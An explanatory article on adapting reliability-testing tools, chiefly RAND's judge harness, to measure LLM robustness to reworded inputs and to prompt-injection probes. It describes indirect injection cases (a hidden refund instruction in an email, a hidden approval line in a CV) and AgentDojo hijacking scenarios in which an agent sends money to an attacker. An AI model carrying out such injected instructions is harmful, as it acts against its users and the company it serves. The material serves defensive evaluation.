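# Adapting reliability evaluation tools to measure LLM robustness to input perturbations

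## Reliability, robustness and prompt injection

Small changes to the text given to a large language model (LLM) can change its output. Suppose a company uses an LLM to handle customer messages. When one customer writes "cancel my subscription", the model cancels it, but when another writes "end my plan", which means the same thing, the model replies with a list of available plans. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give these two phrasings in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and argue that nobody can trust a system with real customers if it fails on such a rewording. Suppose also that a member of staff asks the model to summarise a customer's email. The email contains an instruction near the bottom, in white text on a white background, to issue a full refund, and the model issues it.

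In both failures, a change in the input changed the model's behaviour when it should not have. Whoever wrote the white text intended this, but the customer who wrote "end my plan" did not. Engineers already have tools that check whether a system gives the same result on repeated runs, under small changes and when parts of it break. These tools can measure both kinds of failure once they are adapted, which requires a few definitions.

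### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers call something reliable if it does its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes this definition from an international standard. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a failure definition, an operational envelope and clear evidence.

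Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover wrong results and also unacceptable processes, such as policy breaches, unauthorised actions, leaks of private data and unsafe use of tools. In the email example, the refund makes the run a failure even if the model's summary was perfect. A scorer that looked only at a perfect summary would have passed the run. Under the same definition, a model that passes the customer to a human because it lacks the information to act has behaved reliably.

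The operational envelope is the range of conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold, including who the users are, what kinds of input they send, and which tools the system relies on. If the company had promised only that the model would recognise the exact phrases on its website's menu, "end my plan" would fall outside the envelope and the failure would not count against the claim. Such a narrow promise would be of little use, though. Pan and colleagues include expected adversarial conditions in the envelope, so it also covers the white text.

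Evidence of robustness comes from tests before release, and from monitoring and incident studies afterwards. This evidence goes out of date when somebody changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a policy, and the affected parts then need testing again. A robustness score therefore applies only to the configuration tested, not to the product in general.

NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances, including unanticipated uses. Robustness therefore covers conditions outside the envelope, while a reliability claim covers only those inside it. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, defines a narrower property called stability, which means that the output does not vary under specified perturbations of the input. A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, made to see whether the output changes. Stability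 does not require correctness, so a model that ignored every request to cancel, however the customer phrased it, would still be stable.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service. It defines security separately, as the combination of confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability to authorised users. According to the paper, the two fields had been converging for some time, as engineers in each realised they had to address more than their original concerns, which were accidental faults in reliability and secrecy in security.

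The refund is a failure of reliability, robustness and security, because the service was incorrect, a change in the input caused it, and it altered the company's records without authority. "End my plan" involves only reliability and robustness, since nobody gained access they lacked. A thief who copies the customer database with a stolen password breaches security even if the model still answers every message correctly. Avižienis and colleagues would call the white text an external fault, which can do harm only because the system already contains an internal fault, a vulnerability. Although these problems can overlap, their remedies differ. Pan and colleagues list brittleness under perturbation and injected instructions as separate failure modes. They recommend structured inputs and validation for brittleness. For injected instructions, they recommend isolating the system, checking where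 text came from, and having testers attack the system deliberately.

### The parts of a test harness

A test harness is the software that feeds test items to a system, collects the outputs, scores them and reports the results. Developers use different names for much the same parts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds evaluations in its Inspect software from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms tasks, trials and graders.

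An evaluation starts with a set of items, each pairing an input with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The system under test receives the input. It may be a bare model or an agent, which is a model plus the software that lets it take actions. Testing an agent measures the model and software together. A scorer, which can be a rule, program or model, then decides whether the output is correct. A language model used as a scorer is called a judge. For an agent, the scorer should usually check what happened rather than what the agent wrote. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight as booked when the database may hold no reservation. The same problem can arise when an agent reports that it has cancelled a subscription.

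Repeats are necessary because a model can give different outputs for identical inputs. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The probability of succeeding on all of k runs is called pass^k, and it is often the number that matters for customer service. The report comes last and presents all these scores in a form a person can read.

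An input perturbation changes only the item's input. The target, system, scorer and number of repeats should stay the same, because otherwise a changed result could come from something other than the new wording. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool built on this separation. The tool makes one named change to a text and returns the altered version, without running the model under test or computing a score. With the same settings, simple changes come out identical every time, but changes that need a language model, such as paraphrases, do not. Tran argues that robustness figures from earlier studies were not directly comparable because each study wrote its own version of "add typos".

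The same work shows why the report should include more than an average. In a preview of a larger study, Tran altered only the question in multiple-choice science items. Swapping easily confused words barely changed each model's overall accuracy, yet about fifty answers changed on every model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of items whose result changes in either direction, captures these changes, which largely cancel out in mean accuracy.

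An agent's input includes whatever its tools return, so a tester may perturb an email or a web page without changing the user's request. When the system under test is a judge, its input includes the answer it grades.

### Five kinds of perturbation

Catalogues of perturbations run long (Tran's has 68 entries in 11 families), but for most purposes five kinds are enough.

| Kind | Example | Correct response |
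|---|---|---|
| Character-level | "Cancle my subscripton" | Cancel the subscription |
| Formatting | The original words with extra spaces and a line break | Cancel the subscription |
| Rewording | "End my plan" | Cancel the subscription |
| Added irrelevant text | "It has rained here all week. Cancel my subscription." | Cancel the subscription |
| Injected instruction | An email for summary contains a line demanding a refund | Summarise the email; issue no refund |

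Character-level changes can matter because a model reads tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting requests by what the user wants, which is close to the company's problem. Among the 28 models that were reasonably good at the task, typos did the most damage. Swapping adjacent words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average, and putting everything in lower case did no measurable damage. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its close relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each test used one random draw of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but high accuracy on clean text evidently did not guarantee robustness to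 typos.

Formatting changes are the easiest to defend as harmless because they leave every word in place, but it is less clear which of them hurts performance most. Tran singles out padding (stray quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text) as the most disruptive family in practice. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading commercial model, was relatively robust to padding, but lost about as much performance as openly downloadable models when the researchers altered words or added context. The effect also depended strongly on which part of the prompt they changed.

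Rewording is harder to control. Another language model usually writes the new version, which may differ in meaning from the original or be easier to answer. *Brittlebench* raises the possibility that a model's paraphrase puts a question into the form language models handle best, in which case the test would underestimate how much real rewordings hurt performance. Irrelevant text also needs checking, because a sentence that seems irrelevant to the tester may affect the answer. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a judge confirm that each inserted sentence was irrelevant before including the item.

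Researchers disagree about whether injected instructions belong on this list. Golsefid includes them, and tests models by appending a directive to a school maths problem. The directive ranges from a mild suggestion to a supposed order from an administrator, and the correct response is still the original answer. All four models in the study, none of them recent, at some point fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when given these directives. Tran keeps hidden instructions in the catalogue for defensive testing but marks them as out of scope for robustness because, unlike typos or stray spaces, they add an instruction.

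Tran's caution seems right in one respect, because a typo leaves the correct response unchanged wherever it occurs, but an added instruction may change it. If a customer writes "cancel my subscription" and then "ignore that, I'll keep it", the model should keep the subscription, but the same words in a stranger's email should have no effect. A harness that tests injected instructions therefore has to record where the text appears and who is supposed to have written it.

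### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it do something its user or developer did not ask for. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect injection, a third party puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a document or a web page, and the user is often the victim. A customer who tells a company's model to forget its refund policy is attempting direct injection, while the white text in the email is an example of indirect injection.

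David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a similar case. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the CV for interview. Databases once had a comparable weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart. No such fix exists for language models, because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next.

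Developers label the parts of that run, for example as the user's text or a tool's output, and train models to respect the labels. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the role a model assigns to text depends more on how the text sounds than on its label. Labelling and training can make injection less likely to work without ruling it out, and David C doubts that anyone will ever rule it out completely. The quantity to measure is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system carries out the injected instruction.

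### Consistency and discriminative tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing judges from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The tool groups its tests by whether a change to an answer should change the result. In a consistency test, the harness adds blank lines to an answer or paraphrases it, and a reliable judge gives the same score. In a discriminative test, the harness rewrites the answer so that it breaks the grading rules, and the result should change. Software testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule that links a change in the input to the expected change in the output. The tool also submits identical copies of some items to show how much the scores move when nothing has changed.

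A model can easily pass either kind of test alone. A model that cancelled the subscription of everyone who wrote in would pass every consistency test built from "cancel my subscription" but fail on "do not cancel my subscription", a two-word change that a careless tester might classify as a small edit. Golsefid built one family of discriminative items by making maths problems unanswerable, so that the right response became a refusal or a warning. The models usually detected when essential information was missing, but when the problem had an impossible premise they tended to calculate an answer anyway.

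The result of the user's task should be the same with and without an injected instruction, so the harness can compare the two as in any consistency test. It must also check whether the system followed the injected instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds each scenario from a legitimate user task and a malicious injection task, and counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious one.

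Researchers who run these tests disagree about what the results mean. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability and measure it under natural variation and incidental faults, excluding deliberate attacks. CAISI holds that an injection test must be adapted to the system being tested, since a system that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to one designed for it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies to scoring, because rigid rules for extracting answers marked valid ones as wrong.

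## Turning a judge-testing harness on a model's inputs

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness tests a judge by altering the answers it grades. A company that wants to know whether its model treats "end my plan" the same as "cancel my subscription" needs to alter the questions instead, and measure the model that answers them. Most of the harness's parts can be reused for this, but some of its weaknesses would carry over too, so it helps to understand how the harness works and what its tests showed before converting it.

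### How the harness works

Dev and colleagues describe four stages in the harness. First, it loads a dataset and converts it to a common format with three columns: a request to a model, the model's response, and an expected result (the grade the response should get). Second, it generates altered versions of the responses and checks them. Third, the judge grades the altered responses. Finally, the harness compares those grades with the expected results and writes a report.

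According to RAND's *User Guide*, the expected result may be a label already in the dataset, such as the score that human readers gave an essay. If the dataset has no label, the judge can grade the unaltered response, and that grade becomes the expected result. A judge compared with human labels loses points whenever it disagrees with the human, even if the alteration had no effect on its grade, while a judge compared with its own earlier grade loses points only when its grade changes.

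RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists one discriminative test for single responses, the label flip. A language model rewrites the response to contradict the original while keeping its topic, tone and structure, so a harmful answer becomes harmless or vice versa.

Three of the consistency tests change only the layout, by adding blank lines, extra spaces within sentences or indentation. Another paraphrases the response. Two more lengthen or shorten it while keeping the same facts, to see whether the judge rewards length alone. The harness also resubmits some responses unchanged to measure run-to-run noise.

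For rubrics with several grades, the harness can generate new responses for each score. For example, it gives a model essays that earned a 3 and has it write another. A second model grades the result, and if the grade differs from the target, the harness tries again at a higher temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in a model's word choice. This test measures whether the judge can tell neighbouring scores apart.

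Agent transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did over many steps, need a more elaborate setup. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes a planner model that reads the transcript and picks which of the agent's messages to change, and an editor model that rewrites them one at a time. A third model keeps a running summary so that later edits fit earlier ones, and an optional verifier checks that the finished transcript breaks the rubric. The same setup can also produce transcripts that should pass, to measure how often a judge fails good behaviour.

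All these tests depend on the altered response deserving its expected grade. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the alterations for three of their four datasets and Gemini 3 Pro check them. When Gemini 3 Pro returned safety errors, GPT-4o mini took over the checking, so it was checking its own work. A person could then accept, edit or reject each item on a review screen. The reviewers found nothing to correct in those three datasets. In the fourth, which consisted of agent transcripts, they edited 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to break the rules, but only 2 of the 16 that were supposed to pass. They had to edit so many of the rule-breaking transcripts mainly because GPT-4o, which did the rewriting for this dataset, has safety guardrails that limited the violations it would write.

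### Four judges on four benchmarks

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four judges, all since superseded, using four datasets. In PERSUADE, the judge scores argumentative essays by American school students from 1 to 6. In the other three, it gives a yes-or-no verdict. HarmBench covers harmful content, FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that an agent carries out over several steps.

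To save money and keep manual review practical, the researchers used ten items per test, or sixteen for AgentHarm. The HarmBench percentages, such as 53.33% and 93.33%, are what fifteen items would produce, so the stated ten may be wrong for that dataset. The score is the share of items on which the judge's grade matched the expected result, averaged here over all of each dataset's tests.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
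|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 for AgentHarm) | 37% | 61% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% | 91% |

No judge did well on every dataset. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge, came first or tied for first on three of the datasets and was a close second on PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that the most expensive model is the best judge.

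On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall accuracy but made opposite mistakes. Opus passed 15 of the 16 good transcripts but caught only 11 of the 16 bad ones. Gemini caught 14 of the bad ones but passed only 12 of the good ones. A company that wanted to avoid missing violations would prefer Gemini, but it couldn't tell this from overall accuracy.

These are the results for each test on the other three datasets, averaged over the four judges. A dash marks a test with no reported score.

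| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| New responses written to a target score | 68.0% | – | – |

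Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce a judge's reliability more than wording changes do, but the evidence about layout is weaker than it looks. They also suggest that typos and other human errors would be especially disruptive, though none of their tests contained a typo.

### How much ten items can show

Suppose a judge gets 8 of 10 items right. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%, so the judge could be about as accurate as a coin toss or close to perfect. Intervals computed this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of samples.

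That range comes from the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The more familiar method, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, would give 55% to 105%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated evaluations to show that this method usually makes error bars too narrow on small datasets. If a model gets everything right, the error bars have zero width.

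Averaging over eight tests helps less than it seems to, because all eight use the same ten essays. The tests produce 80 grades, but a single essay that is unusually hard to grade may lower the score on every test.

The harness can estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or resampling the data many times to see how much the score varies. The sample configuration in RAND's guide draws a tenth of the dataset ten times, so each draw from a ten-item test would contain one item. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because they were overconfident almost everywhere in his simulations. His software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. Dev and colleagues give no intervals in their tables, although their conference abstract calls the experiments preliminary.

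The claim about layout also needs a comparison with the identical repeats. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed and 35% of the time with extra blank lines, a difference of about one grade in 40. They did better with indentation or extra spaces than with no change. Their match rate was highest of all the consistency tests on paraphrased essays, though it would be odd if rewriting an essay made a judge more consistent than leaving it alone. On FORTRESS, they did worse with paraphrases than with any layout change.

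On PERSUADE's six-point scale, the four judges' published errors average about 0.8 points for identical repeats, 1.3 for blank lines, 0.7 for indentation and 0.5 for extra spaces. So blank lines may have had a real effect, while the other two layout changes show no sign of one. Paraphrases had a high match rate but were still off by nearly a point on average, so the misses were large. One possible reason is that a language model tidies the prose when it paraphrases a weak student's essay, so the paraphrase may deserve a higher score than the human gave the original.

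A deeper problem is that RAND's sample configuration for PERSUADE uses the human essay score as the expected result, so a match measures agreement with the human. A judge that gives an essay a 4 every time, when the human gave it a 3, would score zero on identical repeats even though it is perfectly stable. The 37.5% therefore combines how often the judges disagreed with the human and how often they disagreed with themselves, and nobody can separate the two using the published average.

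Other work suggests that both can be large. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked the same physics essays six times at temperature zero, the least random setting, and gave only about 10% of them the same mark every time. It ranked the essays in much the same order each time, but that order had almost nothing in common with the human markers'. Newer models are also inconsistent. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), current models graded each final submission three times, and all three scores matched for only 12% of submissions, although they differed by less than 4 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores did tend to match, because it gave scores at the maximum.

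Averaging repeated grades fixes only their instability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores steadier but no more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports each judge's agreement with its own earlier scores separately from its agreement with humans. A converted harness should report both measures for the model.

### From the answer to the question

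RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* lists four modes for the harness, and in all of them a model grades a response or a transcript. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) notes that the harness alters model outputs but not the grading rubric. RAND's documentation also does not describe altering the question to test the model that answers it. The conversion below illustrates what an engineer could do with the harness's parts, and RAND has neither published nor tested it.

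Most of the tests have an obvious counterpart.

| Test | What RAND's harness changes | What the converted test changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The answer now breaks the rubric | "Do not cancel my subscription" | Subscription stays |
| Layout | Blank lines, spaces or indents in the answer | The same, in the customer's message | Subscription ends |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the answer | "End my plan" | Subscription ends |
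| Longer version | The answer says the same at greater length | The customer explains at length why they want to cancel | Subscription ends |
| Identical repeats | Nothing; the judge grades again | Nothing; the model answers again | Subscription ends |

Writing responses to a target score has no close equivalent for model inputs, because an input such as a request to cancel is not graded on a six-level scale. The conversion takes six steps.

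1. Make the model the system under test. In RAND's experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and nobody measured how well it did. In the converted test the model answers every question afresh, and a scorer then marks the answers. The scorer should be a simple rule where possible, such as a check of whether the subscription is still active in the company's database.

2. Perturb the question and leave the answer alone. For a chat model this means changing the customer's message and nothing else. Agents need more care, because RAND's harness edits only the agent's own messages. A converted test has to do the reverse, changing what the user wrote or what a tool returned (which is also where an injection probe would go), and then run the agent again from that point. The rest of the old transcript is useless, since the agent wrote it in response to text that has changed.

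3. Fix the expected result before running anything. The tester writes down what should happen for each variant, and keeps two columns, one for the correct outcome and one for what the model did with the original question. The first column has to be right. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that automatic stress tests assume that a benchmark's labels are sound. If a label is wrong, a model that slips from the right answer into the labelled one will appear to have improved.

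4. Validate each variant before the model sees it. A model other than the one that wrote the variant should check that the expected result still holds, and a person should read at least a sample. Bad variants produce false alarms. If the tester checks them only after seeing the results, it is tempting to throw out the ones that make the model look bad.

5. Repeat the original as well as the variant. The repeats show how much of any change is run-to-run noise, provided the tester runs both versions in the same period on the same model version. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that an upgrade within one model family could shift essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

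6. Compare each item with itself. The tester asks of every question whether the model got it right before and after the change, and counts the four possible combinations.

Some of this needs new code. A tester could set the customer's message as the text to alter, since the harness lets users choose each column's role. But the existing evaluation templates, which RAND's *Developer Guide* lists in a separate folder, are for grading, so the tester would have to write one that has the model respond to the customer. The harness can compare the response directly with the expected column if it is a fixed label such as "cancel" or "list plans", but free text needs an extra scoring stage.

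When that scorer is a judge, the tester can use RAND's harness in its original form to check the judge before relying on it. The judge can still distort the comparison. For example, if reworded questions happen to draw longer answers and the judge favours length, its scores will show an improvement that did not happen. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many such false findings. On rating scales, the risk for most measures of agreement with humans was greatest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". He proposes having people grade a random sample of the answers, estimating the judge's bias from that sample and correcting the overall result. His software requires at least 15 human grades and 50 judged items to do this.

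### Counting what changed

Suppose the company tests 100 requests. The model handles 90 correctly in their original wording and 86 after rewording. The paired results might look like this.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 81 | 9 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 5 |

Nine results changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, but 14 results changed, so the flip rate is 14%.

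To check whether the drop is more than luck, a tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 14 results that changed. If rewording had no overall effect on accuracy, each change would be as likely to be for the better as for the worse, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as nine to five turns up in about 42% of sets of 14 tosses, so the exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.42. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious version for small samples, called mid-p, which gives about 0.30. Neither value is good evidence that rewording lowered accuracy.

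Statistical significance depends on how lopsided the changes are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only 20 items, a fifth as many as the company tested, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. That split gives a p-value of about 0.04.

A high p-value does not show that rewording is harmless. For the company's data, the interval Arawjo recommends for paired pass-or-fail results runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 12. With 1,000 requests and the same proportions, p would fall to about 0.001. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how likely a paired test is to detect a drop of a given size. By that formula, the company would need roughly 700 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point drop at this flip rate.

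The number of requests means the number of distinct requests, because five rewordings of one request are not independent items, and neither are five runs of the same wording. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow, and that the usual correction also fails when the dataset is small. One simple solution is to decide in advance how to reduce each request to a single result, such as the majority outcome of five runs, and to run the paired test on those results.

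Kübler and colleagues at Amazon studied whether compressing a model makes it worse, but their results also matter for input tests. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 items with identical settings, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to up to 2.8%. Rounding causes these flips. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and that small difference can change which word a language model chooses. Deliberately adding randomness causes far more flips. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of results on one large benchmark changed from run to run.

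Interpreting the company's 14% flip rate therefore requires a baseline from one more run of the original requests. If that run flips 1% of the results, rewording has changed the model's behaviour a great deal, even though accuracy barely moved, but if it flips 13%, rewording has had almost no effect.

Kübler and colleagues go further and argue against relying on the flip rate at all. An earlier proposal would have flagged any compressed model whose flip rate reached 5%. They found one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8.7% flips and no measurable loss of accuracy, and another with 9.0% flips and a real loss of 0.8 points. The paired test distinguished the two despite their similar flip rates. They argue for testing the direction of the flips because an even split is a natural expectation, whereas no principle determines how many flips a sound model should have.

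They are right for their purpose. A company compressing a model wants to know whether it got worse, and flips that cancel out don't lower its average. For robustness, however, individual failures matter, because a customer who wrote "end my plan" and got a list of plans is no better off when another customer's odd phrasing happens to work. The flip rate, compared with its baseline, counts those customers, so a converted harness should report it alongside the net drop.

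Flips do not always cancel out. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine leading models as judges. Under scripted pushback, the models changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts, and the changes almost always made the verdicts less accurate overall. The flip rate and the paired test would both detect errors this one-sided.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by removing items that never flip. On one benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs, and removing them kept most of the flips that mattered. This makes sense for detecting a drop in accuracy, because unchanged items add nothing to McNemar's test. But it inflates the flip rate, which rose from 15% to 24% in one of their comparisons only because the stable questions were gone. A company that wants to know how many of its customers a rewording affects has to keep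 the stable requests in.

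## Adding prompt-injection probes to a reliability test

An injection probe is a perturbation that inserts a harmless, detectable instruction into the input to see whether the model follows it. When a tester only rephrases a request, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", the input still contains one task, so each version needs only one pass or fail. A probe leaves the user's request unchanged but adds a task the user didn't ask for, so the harness has to score both whether the model completed the request and whether it followed the inserted instruction.

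### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an employee asks the company's model to read a customer's email and enter the order number in the customer's record. For the probe, the tester inserts an instruction in the email to add a meaningless tag to the same record. The tag is harmless, and a program can easily check for it.

| | Ignored the probe | Followed the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the user's task | The record has the order number and no tag | The record has both |
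| Did not finish the user's task | The record has neither | The record has only the tag |

If the record has both, staff are unlikely to notice a problem because the work they asked for is there. If it has neither, the model may have spotted the instruction and stopped work, or it may have been too weak to do either task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes this second possibility in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often not capable enough to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's creators call "security by incompetence". The company would lose this protection when it upgraded to a better model.

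### Three versions of each item

A comparison of the clean email with the probed one would mix up two effects, because the probe also makes the email longer, and extra text can distract a model whatever it says. The tester therefore runs each item in three versions, often called arms, as in a drug trial:

1. the clean item
2. the same item with harmless text added
3. the same item with the probe added

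The harmless text should have the same length, position and formatting as the probe. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) used controls of this kind to test detectors of injections in agents that read screenshots. It compared a coloured banner containing the injected text with the same banner, in the same place, containing an ordinary interface command, scrambled text or nothing. A detector that also reacted to the control banners was responding partly to the banner itself.

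The harmless text should also contain no instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points out that to-do notes and formatting hints left in a document can steer a model even when nobody meant to attack it. A tester who wants to measure that effect can add a fourth version with such a note, but including the note in the harmless text would spoil the control.

The SEP dataset is a good template for the probe. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. Each of its 9,160 items has a task, some data to process, a simple question to insert as the probe, and a "witness", a word that belongs in the answer to the question but would hardly ever appear otherwise. If the witness appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as data. The probe's text doesn't contain the witness, so a model that merely quotes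 the probe does not trigger the check.

Zverev and colleagues also ran every probe as part of the instructions, where the model should follow it. Among the items where the witness appeared in that run, their separation score is the share where it did not appear when the probe was in the data. This way, a model gets no credit for ignoring a question it could not have answered. The company can do the same by having staff ask for the tag directly and checking that the model can add it.

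### An example with 200 emails

Suppose the company runs 200 emails in all three versions and gets these results.

| Version | Finished the user's task | Followed the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180 (90%) | – |
| Harmless text | 172 (86%) | – |
| Probe | 150 (75%) | 24 (12%) |

Distraction accounts for a drop of 4 percentage points, and the injected instruction for a further 11. The model followed the probe in 24 of the 200 probed runs, an attack success rate of 12%, and in 6 of those 24 it also finished the user's task. The 200 runs divide as follows:

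| | Ignored the probe | Followed the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the user's task | 144 | 6 |
| Did not finish the user's task | 32 | 18 |

A harness that measured only accuracy would report 75% and count those 6 runs as successes, even though the model also followed the injected instruction in each of them. The model completed the task without following the injected instruction in 72% of runs.

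The 11-point loss and the 12% attack success rate overlap only in part. Of the 50 probed runs that failed the user's task, 18 followed the probe and 32 did not. Only 28 emails failed with harmless text, so at least 4 of those 32 passed with harmless text but failed with the probe, even though the model did not obey it. The model may have noticed the instruction and refused to go on, which protects the company but leaves the work undone. The failures may also be run-to-run noise. The tester has to read those transcripts to find out.

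With 200 emails, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from about 8% to 17%. The evidence for distraction is weaker. If 14 emails went from right to wrong when the tester added harmless text, and 6 went the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the 4-point drop could be due to chance. The further loss of 22 emails with the probe is harder to attribute to chance. In the least favourable case, where every email that failed with harmless text passed with the probe, the p-value would still be about 0.02.

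The 12% applies only to this probe, which asks the model to add a meaningless tag. It may overstate the risk from more dangerous injections, because a model that adds the tag may still refuse to issue a refund. It may also understate the risk, because a real attacker can rewrite a failed instruction and try again.

### AgentDojo

*AutoPI* (2026) calls AgentDojo the de facto standard in research on prompt injection against agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Each task has a program that checks whether the agent completed it.

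AgentDojo pairs each user task with each injection task from the same workplace. The bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 of the 629 pairs in the original release. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in a later version, because the office's injection tasks had increased from 6 to 14. Each user task lists the tool calls that solve it, so the tester can put the injection somewhere the agent will probably look. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also run each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it, which shows whether an agent can do it.

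AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, benign utility (the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack), and utility under attack (the share it completes with one). These scores cover the clean and probed versions but not the version with harmless text. That version would be easy to add, because an attack in AgentDojo is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to insert. The tester could write a function that ignores the goal and returns a harmless note.

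In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran all three versions of 36 AgentDojo user tasks on four small open models, each with two different prompts. This gave 288 clean runs, 288 with a benign note and 2,592 with a hostile one. In 186 of the hostile runs, the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's, an outcome that accuracy misses.

Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user's task without adversarial side effects, which ought to exclude runs like those 186. But the program that checks the user's task can pass a run in which the attacker also succeeded, and *SecOPD* states that the scores are not mutually exclusive. A tester should therefore cross-tabulate the two checks for every run, because the averages alone don't show in how many runs both the user's task and the attack succeeded.

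Shahriyar and colleagues also found that the agent saw the injected text in only 1,089 of the hostile runs, or 42%. In the rest, it never opened the document that contained the text. Those runs still provide some evidence about how the whole system behaves, but not about whether the model resists an instruction it has read. If the company's agent had opened only 120 of its 200 emails, the 24 successes would be 20% of those it read. The models in this study were also weak, completing between 2 and 6 of the 12 banking tasks on clean runs, so a low number of successful attacks could easily have been due to incompetence.

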